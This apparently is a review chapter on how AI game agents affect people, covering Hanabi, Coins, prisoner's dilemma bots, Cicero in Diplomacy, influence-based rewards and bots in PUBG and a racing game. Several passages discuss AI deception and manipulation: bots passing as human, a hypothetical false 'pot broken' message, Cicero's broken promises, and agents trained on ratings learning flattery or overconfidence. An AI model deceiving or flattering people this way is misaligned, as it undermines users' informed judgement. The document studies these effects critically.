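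The joint score doesn't have this problem, because it varies from person to person, but it is noisy, which makes it look like a worse predictor than it should. Siu and colleagues conclude that an agent's average score with other agents predicts people's ratings better than its score with people. But each person's joint score came from only three games, so it depended a lot on the cards, while the scores between agents were averages over at least 125 games per pairing. A fairer comparison would use each agent's average score over all its human partners. Their data show that the joint score is a poor guide to one person's opinion, but not that it is a worse guide than self-play to which agents people like.

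### Visibly bad moves

Individual moves offer a more convincing explanation of the ratings. Some moves in Hanabi are bad whatever the partner does next. Discarding a card that the player knows is playable is worse than playing it, and playing a card that the player knows is unplayable loses a life. Siu and colleagues count only mistakes that a person can recognise within a single turn.

Participants could also press a button whenever the agent's last move seemed questionable, a term that was not defined for them. Of the presses after the agent played a card, 43% were for a card that was unplayable given the information the agent had. Of the presses after a discard, 13% were for a card that was playable given that information. These mistakes account for a surprisingly large share of the complaints, since the agents almost never made them in games with each other. Most of the presses after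 a discard must have had another cause, though.

Siu and colleagues estimate that discarding known playable cards one percentage point more often is associated with a teamwork rating 9 points lower, on a scale they give as 0 to 35. Apart from RandomBot, the agents' rates ranged from about 0% to 0.5%, so one percentage point is twice the range observed among them. The correlation doesn't prove that these discards lowered the ratings, because agents that make them may have other faults.

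Still, the idea fits the complaints from 2021. A single foolish move has little effect on an average joint score, but a person who sees their partner throw away a card they had just hinted at may stop trusting its other moves. It would be easy to test this directly by adding a few such mistakes to one agent's play for half the participants and improving its play elsewhere to keep the average score the same.

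### Warmth, competence and playing again

Hanabi partners always want the same result, but in a mixed-motive game people also have to judge whether the agent is on their side. Psychologists call this quality warmth and distinguish it from competence, the ability to get what one wants. *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) studied both in Coins, a game in which two players of different colours collect coins in a small room. Collecting any coin earns a player 1 point, but collecting a coin of the other player's colour takes 2 points from that player.

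Suppose 20 coins of each colour appear. If both players take only their own colour, each gets 20 points. If each takes half of both colours, each gains 20 points but loses 20 because the other player took 10 coins of their colour, so both end up with 0.

The researchers trained a selfish agent and a prosocial one, which learned to balance its reward with its partner's. They also made a second version of each by replacing half its moves with random ones. In the first study, 101 people played 12 one-minute rounds. They rated the agent after each round and, after every second round, said which agent they preferred. They rated the prosocial agents as much warmer and the agents without random moves as more competent. Ratings of warmth and competence accounted for 44% of the variation in stated preferences, compared with 36% for the person's own score.

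Warmth strongly increased people's preference for an agent, but competence slightly reduced it. McKee and colleagues found this surprising. One possible reason is that a skilful selfish partner is better at taking other people's coins, and people did prefer the clumsy selfish agent to the steady one. That can't be the whole explanation, because the effect remained after the researchers took the person's score into account. They found the same pattern in a second study with 99 people and no negative rewards.

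These are stated preferences, or what people say they prefer. Participants may guess which answer the researchers hope for, or answer politely because their answer has no consequences for them. A revealed preference is what someone chooses when the choice affects them. In a third study, 301 people each played a round with one agent, rated it, and then decided whether to play the next round with the same agent or alone. Perceived warmth again predicted the choice. Each extra unit of warmth multiplied the odds of playing together by 2.1, enough to turn an even chance into about 68%. Perceived competence did not significantly predict the choice. The person's score explained 10% of the variation in choices, while the warmth and competence ratings together explained 24%.

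McKee and colleagues conclude that stated and revealed preferences correspond closely, so asking people is a reasonable and easy substitute for giving them a real choice. Participants did favor the same kinds of agent under both methods. But different people took part in the studies, and the alternative was another agent in the first two and playing alone in the third. To find out whether people do what they say, researchers would have to collect both a stated preference and a real choice from the same person. The choice also affected only one extra round of about a minute, and someone choosing a partner for a month of ranked games might care more about winning.

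People can prefer an agent without feeling good about playing with it. Many described the selfish agents with anger, but several felt guilty for taking advantage of the prosocial ones.

### Performance against preference

In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025) tested whether what people choose differs from what scores best. In their game, a person and an agent share a circular field and intercept moving targets worth different numbers of points, with either 5 or 15 targets present at a time. The stated goal is to get the highest possible team score.

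They built five agents from one planning program:

- Ignorant plans the best route for itself and takes no account of which target the person is chasing.
- Omit does the same but leaves out the targets that the person is about to reach.
- Divide also stays out of the half of the field where the person is.
- Delay works like Omit but pauses before choosing each new target, so that it doesn't outscore the person merely by being quick.
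- Bottom-Feeder works like Omit but goes for the least valuable targets.

Each of 287 people played with two of these agents, rated both and chose one, and then repeated this with the other number of targets. These are the shares of comparisons in which people chose each agent:

| Agent | With up to 5 targets | With up to 15 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | 49% | 68% |
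| Delay | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | 67% | 44% |

The Ignorant agent collected more points than any other agent, and when there were few targets, its teams also had the highest total score. Yet people rejected it about four times out of five. Their own scores were lowest when they played with it, and it often took targets they were already heading for. The team's score hardly mattered to them. They preferred agents whose scores were close to their own, and minded falling behind the agent more than getting ahead of it.

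Omit gave the most useful result. Its teams scored almost as much as Ignorant's with few targets and slightly more with many, and people chose Omit about three times as often as Ignorant. Respecting the person's intentions therefore lowered the team's score little or not at all. When targets were scarce, people liked Bottom-Feeder best, although it left the valuable targets for them and its teams scored less than Omit's.

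The team score may have mattered so little partly because Mayer and colleagues paid every participant a flat $5, so choosing a weaker partner cost participants nothing. McKee and colleagues paid by the point, and in their studies the participant's score did help predict preferences.

Mayer and colleagues correctly predicted 81% to 84% of choices from people's ratings but only 62% from scores and other records of play, when guessing would get about half right. McKee's comparison of ratings with scores also favored ratings. But in both cases the same person gave the ratings and made the choice, within minutes of each other. One of Mayer's questions was whether the agent was fun to play with, which is close to asking for the choice in advance. If one group's ratings predicted what a different group chose, that would be much better evidence that ratings capture something about the agent itself.

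### Using opinions to train agents

If people abandon partners they dislike, however well those partners play, it seems natural to train agents to be liked. But reinforcement learning takes far more games than people could ever rate. Siu and colleagues therefore want to use measures that predict people's opinions but that a computer can calculate without human ratings. They propose a reward that combines game scores with measures such as the variety of an agent's actions and how often it makes visibly bad moves. McKee and colleagues also suggest training on people's preferences, but warn that a measure tends to stop being useful when it becomes a target.

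Rewarding an agent for varied actions could lower its teamwork ratings, even though variety and ratings were positively correlated (r = 0.30) among the seven agents other than RandomBot. RandomBot had the most varied actions of all eight agents, and people rated it lowest. The correlation held among competent agents that nobody had trained for variety, and an agent trained to maximise variety would end up well outside that group. Penalising visibly bad moves is much safer, since these moves usually hurt the score as well.

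A few moves that look bad are excellent. In AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, commentators at first thought its 37th move was a mistake, but it proved decisive. An agent trained never to look foolish would avoid such moves. Siu and colleagues suggest that the agent could instead explain unusual moves to its partner in advance, which many settings would allow but the rules of Hanabi do not.

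If developers could collect unlimited human ratings, they could train on those directly and avoid the problem with substitutes, but the problem with the ratings would remain. A kitchen agent that started displaying "Great teamwork!" whenever the person delivered a soup might well get higher ratings without playing any differently, and training on those ratings would then reinforce the compliments. The same training could produce something like Bottom-Feeder, which lets the person win the valuable targets while the team falls behind.

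Whether that is a fault depends on what the agent is for. In a game people play for fun, an agent mostly needs to be enjoyable to play with, so the *Honor of Kings* players who happily gave up a few wins for more highlights made a reasonable choice. Players can also see for themselves whether a partner steals their coins or ignores their hints. But people ask for advice about a used car or a medical question because they don't know the answer, so they usually can't tell whether the agent is right. An agent trained to please them could learn to sound more certain than it should, and its trust ratings would rise as its users moved from under-reliance to over-reliance.

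A developer who trains an agent on ratings needs a test that the agent can't pass just by being pleasant. One option is to have the agent make a known proportion of wrong recommendations, both before and after training, and compare how often people accept its right and wrong advice. If acceptance of both has risen by the same amount, the agent has become more persuasive, and its users are no better at noticing when it is wrong.

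## How agents change what people do

After ten games with an agent, people rarely play the way they did in the first. Carroll and colleagues' participants, for example, learned to keep out of their agents' way, and scores rose although the agents had not changed. Researchers need a record of the person's behaviour to study such changes, because they can't tell from a joint score who changed, or from a trust rating what the person now does differently.

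### Adaptation, influence, manipulation and carry-over

Adaptation is a change in how a person plays after learning how an agent plays. An agent has influenced a person if the person would have acted differently after a different action by the agent. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving the person or bypassing their judgement. Carry-over effects persist after the agent is gone and can also change how the person plays with other people.

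The Coordination Ring kitchen, where cooks circulate in one direction or the other, can illustrate all four:

| | Example | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | The person learns that the agent always goes clockwise, and starts doing the same | The person's routes over many games, compared with those of people who had another partner |
| Influence | The agent steps into a corridor, and the person turns back | What the person does when the agent steps in, and when it doesn't, at random |
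| Manipulation | The agent displays "pot broken" to keep a working pot for itself | The message, the agent's own data about the pot, and what the person does with and without the message |
| Carry-over | The person still goes clockwise when cooking with a friend | Later games with other people, compared with those of people who never met the agent |

The comparisons matter because people get better at the game in general as well as adapting to a particular agent. Replacing the agent with an unfamiliar one is one way to separate the two. General skill should carry over to the new agent, but knowledge of the old agent's habits won't help and may hurt. Measuring influence requires randomisation because two cooks may move together only because both have seen that the soup is ready.

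Bypassing someone's judgement is the hardest of these to observe, because it can be done without a false statement. A flashing red countdown might hurry a person into a bad choice even if the time shown is correct. Researchers could explain the trick to some participants and see whether they then choose differently, but this would miss tricks that work even on people who know about them.

### Slightly random bots in human groups

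An agent can influence people it never interacts with directly. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) gave groups of 20 players a colouring problem. Each player held one position in a network and picked one of three colours, and the group had to colour the network so that no two neighbours matched. Players saw only their own colour and their neighbours'. They had five minutes and were paid according to how quickly the group finished.

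Groups often get stuck in this game. Every player may already have the colour that is rarest among their neighbours, so nobody can do better by changing, even though a clash remains somewhere in the network. To get the group unstuck, someone has to choose a colour that looks wrong given their neighbours' colours.

In most sessions, the researchers put simple programs, or bots, in three of the 20 positions. The bots chose colours at random 0%, 10% or 30% of the time and otherwise picked colours that reduced clashes with their neighbours. The researchers placed them in the best-connected positions, the worst-connected ones or random ones, which made nine combinations of randomness and placement. Altogether, 4,000 people took part in 230 sessions.

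Groups without bots solved 20 of 30 problems, with a median time of 232 seconds. Groups whose best-connected positions held bots that acted randomly 10% of the time solved 17 of 20, with a median of 103 seconds (p = 0.015). None of the other eight combinations differed significantly from the groups without bots. Because this was the best of nine comparisons, a strict correction would raise its p-value to about 0.14, though an overall test did find differences among the conditions (p = 0.024). Shirado and Christakis ran 20 more sessions with 340 new people who knew about the bots. Solution times did not differ significantly from those in the first experiment, which makes the result considerably more credible.

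The bots also changed how people played with each other. Bots that never chose at random made the people around them choose less randomly too, and groups stayed stuck for longer. When bots chose at random 10% of the time, the central players became more random and the players at the edges less so. Clashes that nobody could resolve locally became less of a problem, even between people who had no bot as a neighbour. The more random the bots were, the less satisfied people were with their neighbours, so a developer who relied on ratings might have removed the randomness that helped.

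Shirado and Christakis suggest that such bots can teach people. But the bots stayed in the network throughout, so the experiment shows that influence spread from person to person without showing whether the habit would last once the bots were gone. Researchers could test this by removing the bots and giving the same people a new network.

In a later experiment, the bots intervened in people's choice of partners. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, had 1,024 people in 64 networks play a public-goods game, in which contributing benefits others at a cost to oneself. Cooperation usually declines in such games, but with these bots it rose from 60.4% to 79.4%. Shirado and Christakis report that even a single bot could help, and that the bots worked when people knew they were bots.

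### Cooperation over many rounds

The players in the colouring game all wanted the same outcome, but in the prisoner's dilemma, a standard mixed-motive game, each player is tempted to betray the other. In one common version, two players who cooperate get 3 points each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns more points in any single round, whatever the other player does, but over 50 rounds two steady cooperators get 150 points each and two steady defectors get only 50 each.

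*Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) compared 25 algorithms for repeated two-player games. Only S++ was among the best on all six performance measures when playing with other algorithms. But with people, it reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30% of rounds, and people did not cooperate consistently with each other either.

S++ has a set of ready-made strategies, some for offering a fair bargain and others for bullying its partner. It also estimates the average payoff it can achieve, called its aspiration level. It selects a strategy that could reach that level, follows it for several rounds, and then adjusts the level based on the rewards it received. Crandall and colleagues built a new version, S#, that also announces its current plan in sentences from a fixed list and favours strategies that fit its partner's latest proposal. Such messages are known as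 cheap talk because sending them doesn't reduce a player's payoff or commit the player to anything.

The researchers tested their algorithms with 220 people in 472 repeated games. In the final study, 66 people played three games with each other and with the algorithm S#, through an interface that hid their partner's identity. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Many participants couldn't tell S# from a person, although it sent more threats and hostile remarks and less praise than people did.

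Comparing games with and without messages shows that talk changed what people did, but not how much of the change came from S#'s messages, because people could send messages too. A condition in which S# sent random sentences from the same list would help separate the effect of its messages from the effect of people's messages.

Pairs of S# cooperated more than pairs of people did. In their preprint, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2017) attribute this to the many people who defected after cooperation had been established, which almost always lowered their own payoff, and to the sizeable share who broke promises. S# seldom did either, since its messages described what it was about to do. The researchers estimate that human pairs would have done nearly as well as pairs of S# if everyone had kept cooperating and kept their promises as reliably as S# did.

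### The effect of disclosure

Crandall and colleagues' participants didn't know when they were playing with a machine. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) tested how much this matters in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*. They randomly assigned 698 people to play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with either a person or S++. They told about half of each group the truth about whether their partner was a person or a machine, and the rest the opposite. This design separates the effect of how the partner plays from the effect of what people believe the partner is.

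People cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with other people, averaged across partners labeled as bots and partners labeled as humans. But they cooperated less when they thought their partner was a bot. Truthfully telling them so lowered cooperation with the bot by about ten percentage points, enough to cancel its advantage over human partners. Telling another 190 people that players do better if they treat the bot like a human made essentially no difference.

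The label had no significant effect in the first round, but it did in the second and third, even when the partner had made the same moves. So people may have interpreted a supposed bot's moves differently rather than starting out hostile.

The bot also adapted. When people knew they were playing a bot, they defected more, which lowered its aspiration level further and made it less likely to try for mutual cooperation. Some of the gap in later rounds could therefore come from the bot's reaction to the people. The experiment measures the label's effect on the whole interaction, rather than human prejudice alone.

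A bot that passes as a person to gain those ten points manipulates its partner in the sense defined above, because its influence depends on a false belief. The partner may still benefit. In games with bots, people who cooperated more also tended to earn more (r = 0.58), so the deception could appear as an improvement on a measure of human gain. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues point out that a bot can't ask permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a bot, so people would have to agree to a general policy in advance.

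### Exploiting a cooperative machine

People might cooperate less with machines because they expect machines to be selfish, or because they don't mind taking advantage of them. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) used one-off games to distinguish between these explanations, so players couldn't adapt or build a reputation. Participants knew whether their partner was a person or an AI agent, and the AI agent cooperated as often as people had in the same game.

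In their Trust game, the first player can end the game at once, with 30 points each, or pass the decision to the second player. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first gets nothing. The table shows how often people cooperated in four games, and how often they expected their partner to cooperate:

| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with AI | Expected it from a person | Expected it from AI |
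|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

None of the differences in expectation was statistically significant, so distrust is a poor explanation for the drop in cooperation. A simple desire to beat the machine doesn't explain it either. In Stag Hunt, a player who betrays a cooperative partner finishes ahead of the partner but earns fewer points than by cooperating, and people cooperated with AI about as often as with a person. People exploited the agent when doing so earned them more points. A questionnaire about trust would have missed this, since people had similar expectations of both partners but treated them differently.

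These people may not have done anything wrong, because the agent had no use for the points and taking all 100 hurt nobody. In follow-up experiments, though, Karpus and colleagues told half the participants that the agent earned money for an institution, and people still exploited it in the Trust game. Exploitation would matter more on the road, where a driver who cuts in front of a self-driving car that gives way delays its passengers.

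The effect varies between countries. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the Trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan. In the Trust game, 66% of second players cooperated with a person and 56% with AI, but the difference was not significant. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rates were 41% and 42%. People who had exploited a cooperative AI agent rated their guilt at 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States, on a scale from 0 to 6.

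People in Japan may still treat the two partners differently, because the moderate drop in the Trust game could be real. The difference between the Japanese and American samples was statistically significant in the Trust game (p = 0.006) but not in the prisoner's dilemma. The American data came from the earlier experiments, so the study tests whether the effect extends to Japan but doesn't replicate it in the United States.

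### Language models as partners

Newer experiments replace algorithms like S++ with language models, which can hold a conversation. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a chatbot. One exchange of messages before play raised cooperation from 49% to 84%. Chatting before every round raised it by less than one further percentage point. When people could chat, they cooperated with the AI partner at least as much as with a human one.

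People also used different strategies with human and AI partners, which the cooperation rates don't show. The most common strategy with a human partner was tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move, while the most common with the AI partner was unconditional cooperation. Both give the same result as long as the partner cooperates. If the partner defects for ten rounds, then under the payoffs given earlier, tit-for-tat earns 9 points because it gets nothing only in the first round, while unconditional cooperation earns nothing at all. Researchers could measure how exposed people are to this loss by having the agent start defecting halfway through and counting the rounds before people respond.

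This looks like the opposite of algorithm exploitation, but the experiments differ. Karpus and colleagues' games allowed no talk and lasted one round, so people had no future cooperation to protect. The importance of messages fits Crandall and colleagues' results better. Labels can still matter in repeated games. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), 30 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with partners described as a human, a rule-based AI or a language model. The description affected most of the cooperative behaviours measured, though 30 people are too few to estimate such effects precisely.

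### Winning, cooperating and persuading in Diplomacy

*Diplomacy* is a board game in which seven players, each controlling a European power before the First World War, compete for territories called supply centres. Players negotiate before each turn, then submit orders for their armies and fleets. They need allies to get ahead, but only one can win, so alliances tend to end in betrayal. Cicero, an agent that Meta introduced in 2022, combines a language model with a strategic planner. In an online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players with more than one game.

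Those results measure winning, but *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Cicero was also good at persuasion and deception. The researchers ran 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. The people knew a computer was taking part. Before each round of negotiation, they entered their planned moves, and the researchers recorded Cicero's planned moves from its software.

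With plans, messages and final orders all on record, the researchers could define two kinds of event:

- Persuasion occurs if one player suggests a move that was not in the other's original plan, and the move then appears in the other's final orders.
- A broken commitment occurs if a player promises a move, and the move does not appear in that player's final orders.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It would have won about 14 if every seat had had an equal chance, because copies of it held 99 of the 168 seats. It also averaged more supply centres than people did with each of the seven powers. As Austria, for example, it finished with an average of 7.9, and people finished with 1.0.

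People were better than Cicero at persuasion. Both attempted it in about 8% of their messages, but people succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade another person, while Cicero succeeded in 10.9%. These rates come from before-and-after comparisons, so they include some moves that players would have switched to anyway. This probably affects both rates and is unlikely to explain why people's rate is about twice Cicero's.

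Promise-keeping is the closest measure of cooperation in these records. Wongkamjan and colleagues used a program to detect broken commitments, and it flagged 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. Only about half of these cases were real, so the difference is weak evidence that Cicero is more honest. The definition also counts sincere promises that a player later breaks to defend against an attack. To show that Cicero manipulated someone, researchers would need to check whether a promise contradicted its plan when it sent the message. Cicero's recorded plans could allow this check, but human players stated their plans only once a turn.

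People thought Cicero lied more than it apparently did. They marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They also reported lying more often to Cicero (273 of 5,151 messages, or 5.3%) than to other people (45 of 2,276, or 2.0%). This fits earlier research, cited in *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, that found people more willing to lie and cheat when they believe they are dealing with a machine.

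How much Cicero's messages help it win remains unclear. In 180 games between seven copies of Cicero, Wongkamjan and colleagues let three copies communicate. Exchanging messages about moves added about 0.2 supply centres compared with exchanging random messages, with an interval that includes zero. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. But copies of the same program may gain little from messages because they already plan in the same way. Like the all-model Werewolf contest, these games don't show how the messages affect people. A better test would have people play against Cicero with its messages switched on in some games and off in others.

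### Rewarding an agent for influence

Some researchers make influence part of an agent's training. Jiang, Croft and Burke (2026), in *Influence-Based Reward Modulation for Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Interaction*, use a measure called transfer entropy. In simplified form, it is

TE = H(agent's action, given its own past) − H(agent's action, given its own past and the person's),

where H is uncertainty in bits. Suppose that an agent's own past gives no clue whether it will step left or right, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the person's recent moves settle the matter, the remaining uncertainty is 0 and TE is 1 bit. TE is 0 if the agent ignores the person.

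The agent's reward is r + φ × TE, where r depends on achieving its goal, TE measures how much its actions depend on the person's, and φ sets the weight of TE. A positive φ trains the agent to be influenced by the person, and a negative φ trains it to resist that influence. The idea behind a positive φ is that a responsive agent is easier to understand, which lets the person steer it.

In the test game, a person and an agent approach each other from opposite ends of a corridor, each with a secret instruction either to meet the other or to pass. Both can succeed only if their instructions match. In simulation, when the goals matched, pairs of ordinary agents succeeded in 63.5% of games and pairs of responsive agents in 91.7%. When the goals conflicted, responsive agents were at a disadvantage, losing to ordinary agents 63% of the time.

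The human results were much weaker. Twenty-six people played 100 rounds with each of three agents. When the goals matched, they succeeded more often with the responsive agent than with the resistant one (p = 0.022). But they did not do significantly better with the responsive agent than with the ordinary one, whether the goals matched (p = 0.62) or conflicted (p = 0.17). Another 21 people walked down a real corridor towards a robot, 80 times with each of two policies, responsive and resistant. The difference between the two fell just short of significance when the goals matched (p = 0.057). That experiment had no ordinary robot for comparison. The evidence suggests that an agent that resists influence is a worse partner than one that welcomes it, but it does not yet suggest that the extra reward improves on ordinary training.

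Jiang and colleagues also tested the reward on a simulated car on a motorway. When the reward had a high positive weight, the car drove faster, kept shorter gaps and crashed more. They suggest that the car may have been approaching others from behind to make them change lanes. A reward meant to make an agent responsive can apparently also teach it to provoke others so that it has something to respond to. Developers who use such a reward should record how the agent affects others as well as how it responds to them.

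### Habits that fail with other people

Imagine a Hanabi agent, W, that uses a red hint to mean "play your newest card". It never explains this, but games go badly until the person works it out. One group plays ten games with W, and another group of similar people plays ten games with human partners. Everyone then plays with a stranger who has never met W. The scores are invented:

| Average score | Practised with W | Practised with people |
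|---|---|---|
| First practice game | 12 | 17 |
| Tenth practice game | 22 | 19 |
| Afterwards, with a stranger | 11 | 18 |

By the tenth game, W looks like the better partner by three points, but people who practised with it score seven points lower with a stranger than those who practised with people. The improvement from 12 to 22 is adaptation, and the loss with strangers is carry-over. W has not manipulated anyone, because it has not misled them. If it displayed "all good players use this rule", it would be deceiving people about the rule that harms their later games.

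Whether the loss matters depends partly on how long it lasts. Many people can switch between two sets of habits, as drivers do when they visit a country where people drive on the other side of the road. If W's former partners score 18 by their third game with a stranger, the loss matters little. Researchers therefore need to measure several games after the switch.

Habits learned from a machine can fade quickly. In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, an algorithm introduced good solutions that went against people's biases. These solutions were soon lost as people passed them on, unless people encountered them repeatedly. The same process might limit both the damage from W's private code and the benefit of an agent that taught people something useful.

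The score with a stranger also depends on who the stranger is. If W became popular, most strangers would know its code, and two people who had each learned from W might score 22 together. W would then have created a shared convention, like the written ones Hanabi players already use. Strangers are more likely to play badly together if several popular agents each teach a different code. Researchers could measure this by adapting the cross-play test for agents. Groups of people would practise with different agents, then play in pairs drawn from the same group or from different groups. If pairs from the same group scored 22 and mixed pairs scored 11, the agents would have divided people who could otherwise have played well together.

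## Effects on human opponents

Agents also affect the people who play against them. Someone who plays chess against a program every evening may start playing more or give up the game, and may get better or worse at beating other people.

The strongest opponent may not be the best one for the person playing it. By the Elo formula, a beginner rated 1200 who faces a program rated 3600 can expect to score about one point in a million games. The beginner will almost certainly lose whatever they try, so the result teaches them almost nothing. They could still learn a lot by using the same program to find their mistakes.

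Researchers can measure at least three outcomes for a human opponent, and a change in one may not mean a change in the others:

- Willingness to keep playing, which they usually measure as games or hours per week.
- Performance during play, meaning results against the opponents at hand. This goes up when the opponents get weaker, even if the person plays exactly as before.
- Lasting skill, meaning how well the person plays later, without help and against new opponents.

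An AI opponent that lets people win might keep them playing but teach them nothing, while a demanding one might teach a lot to the few people who keep playing.

### Difference-in-differences

When a company adds AI opponents to a game, researchers usually can't choose who meets them. They often estimate the effect with a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in one group with the change in another. Here is an invented example:

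| Matches per week | Before the bots | After the bots | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who meet bots | 4 | 7 | +3 |
| Players who don't | 3 | 5 | +2 |

Players who met bots went from 4 to 7 matches per week after the bots arrived, while the other group went from 3 to 5, so the estimated effect is (7 − 4) − (5 − 3) = 1 match per week. The first group's increase alone is 3, but 2 of those matches may be due to something that affected everyone, such as a school holiday. The difference between the groups after the bots arrived is 2, but the first group already played one more match per week before then.

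The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the bots both groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can't observe this directly. They can check whether the groups followed similar trends before the bots appeared, but something else might still have affected only one group at the same time as the bots did. If the players who met bots were mostly students and the others mostly had jobs, the holiday could have caused the extra match.

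### Weak bots in PUBG

In *PUBG: Battlegrounds*, dozens of players land on one map and fight until one player or team is left. By 2020 many players were very experienced, and newcomers kept losing. The developer began filling some places in some matches with bots. *Interlopers or Catalysts?* used difference-in-differences to study the change and found that people who met the bots played more and teamed up with friends more often. Both effects were stronger among novices.

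The size of the effect depends on how one expresses it. The *Online Appendices for “Interlopers or Catalysts?”* cover 3,798 players over 36 weeks and estimate an increase of 0.25 games per week, or about one extra game a month. Poisson regression, which can handle weeks with no games, gives an increase of 78%. A third estimate is a rise of 0.177 in the logarithm of games per week. That would normally mean about 19% more games, since e^0.177 is 1.19, but players had many weeks with no games, and zero has no logarithm. The common remedy is to add 1 to every count before taking the logarithm, and a 19% increase in "games plus one" can be a much larger percentage increase in games.

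Play time has the same problem, because the bots were associated with a large percentage increase in a very small amount of play. According to the University of Florida's *Video game AI opponents boost play time, gaming with friends*, players spent about 50% more time in the game. The estimate without logarithms, given in the appendices, is about 2.5 extra minutes per week for players who had averaged around 3 minutes.

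The researchers ruled out some simple explanations for the increase in play. Waiting times between matches did not change significantly. Matches with bots were about 21% shorter, which could explain why people played more matches, but total play time also rose. The bots were introduced during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people were stuck at home, but difference-in-differences removes the part of the increase that both groups shared.

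Self-selection is harder to deal with. The main treated group was limited to people who, after their first match with bots, played only matches with bots, so it left out anyone who tried the bots and went back to human-only matches. When the researchers analysed those players separately, the estimated rise in their games was 0.127 on the logarithmic scale, compared with 0.162 for people who played only matches with bots once the policy began. For games with friends, the rise was 0.020, compared with 0.083.

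The start date is also a problem. Treatment begins in the week of a player's first match with bots, so every treated player played that week, while players in the comparison group might not have. The estimated rise in the share of games played with friends was 33 percentage points in that first week and between 8 and 11 points in the following eight weeks. The later figures are more believable, but even they may be too high, because players who quit before meeting a bot could never join the treated group.

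On the other hand, the friends measure had moved in parallel in both groups during the eight weeks before. The treated players had played more to begin with, but when the researchers compared players with similar histories, the estimate for games fell only to 0.154. They also calculated that an unrecorded factor would have to more than double a player's odds of being treated to explain away the rise in games. Being in the mood to play a lot that month might have that large an effect. The bots probably increased play, but randomly assigning players to matches with and without bots would give a much better idea of how much.

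### The indirect measure of confidence

The researchers attribute the extra play to self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can succeed at something. Players eliminated more opponents and took this as a sign of their own ability, which made them want to play more and feel more useful to their friends.

Game records don't measure players' confidence in their own skill, so the researchers used the average distance from which a player eliminated opponents as a proxy. Long shots are harder, and good players make more of them. But weak bots may be easier to hit from far away, so the distance could increase without any change in confidence. The researchers also used this distance to sort players into novices and experts, so it had to represent both skill and confidence.

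Interviews with ten players somewhat support the confidence explanation. All ten said they would rather continue after several matches with eliminations than after several without. This is unsurprising and also fits other explanations, such as that winning is fun. A short questionnaire about confidence, given before and after players' first few matches with bots, would test the explanation more directly.

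### AI drivers in a racing game

A field study of an online racing game, published in 2026, found the opposite effect on play. The game replaced rule-based opponents with AI-powered ones. The study also used difference-in-differences, with matched groups of players, and found that the new opponents reduced engagement and performance on average.

They traced this to two opposing effects. The AI drivers made races more immersive, which encouraged people to play and improved their results, but also more competitive, which discouraged people and held back their progress. The second effect was evidently larger for the average player.

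| | *PUBG* | Racing game |
|---|---|---|
| New opponents | Weak bots | AI drivers that made races more competitive |
| What they replaced | Some of the human opponents | Rule-based opponents |
| Who responded best | Novices | Skilled and competition-oriented players |
| Average effect on play | Increase | Decrease |

Opponent strength is the most convincing explanation for the difference. It also explains why novices responded best in one game and skilled players in the other, since weak bots give novices a chance to win and strong ones give experts a competitive race. Results within the racing game also support this explanation. People played most when their opponents were about as good as they were, but performed best against weak ones.

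Different comparison groups could produce the same contrast even if the studies' findings are consistent. Suppose players rate a match against experienced people 4 out of 10, against strong AI 5, against rule-based opponents 6 and against weak bots 7. Replacing experienced people with weak bots then raises the rating by 3 points, while replacing rule-based opponents with strong AI lowers it by 1.

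Disclosure may matter too, since *PUBG* players usually couldn't tell during a match which opponents were bots. Genre may also matter, since a weak player may be out of a shooter within minutes but usually finishes a race. The two games differ in too many ways for a comparison to show how much either factor matters. The best test of opponent strength would randomly assign players of one game to weak, equal or strong AI opponents and keep everything else the same.

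In the racing game, engagement and performance were highest with a moderate proportion of AI opponents and lower with very few or very many. An average effect for the whole game may therefore not apply if a developer plans to add only one or two.

### Benefits that depend on not knowing

If the researchers are right about confidence, some of the benefit in *PUBG* comes from players thinking they had beaten people when they had beaten bots. Players were only partly deceived, because they knew that some matches contained bots and could identify them in the match records afterwards. Still, the bots' design makes the mistake easy, and *Interlopers or Catalysts?* treats the difficulty of telling them from people as part of the reason they work.

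Whether this benefits players depends on what they want. Someone who wants a relaxing evening can have one even if the opponents were bots. But a player who wants to be able to beat other people, and is proud of eight eliminations that included six bots, is further from that goal than they think. They may also find a human-only match with their friends much harder than they expected.

The developer could show half the players, at the end of each match, how many of their eliminations were bots. If those players kept playing as much as the others, the benefit wouldn't depend on players not knowing about the bots. At least some would probably keep playing. One player the researchers interviewed liked matches with bots because the opponents were easier, and used them to try out new weapons and tactics. Disclosure can also have drawbacks, though, as the experiments on cooperation with labelled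 bots showed.

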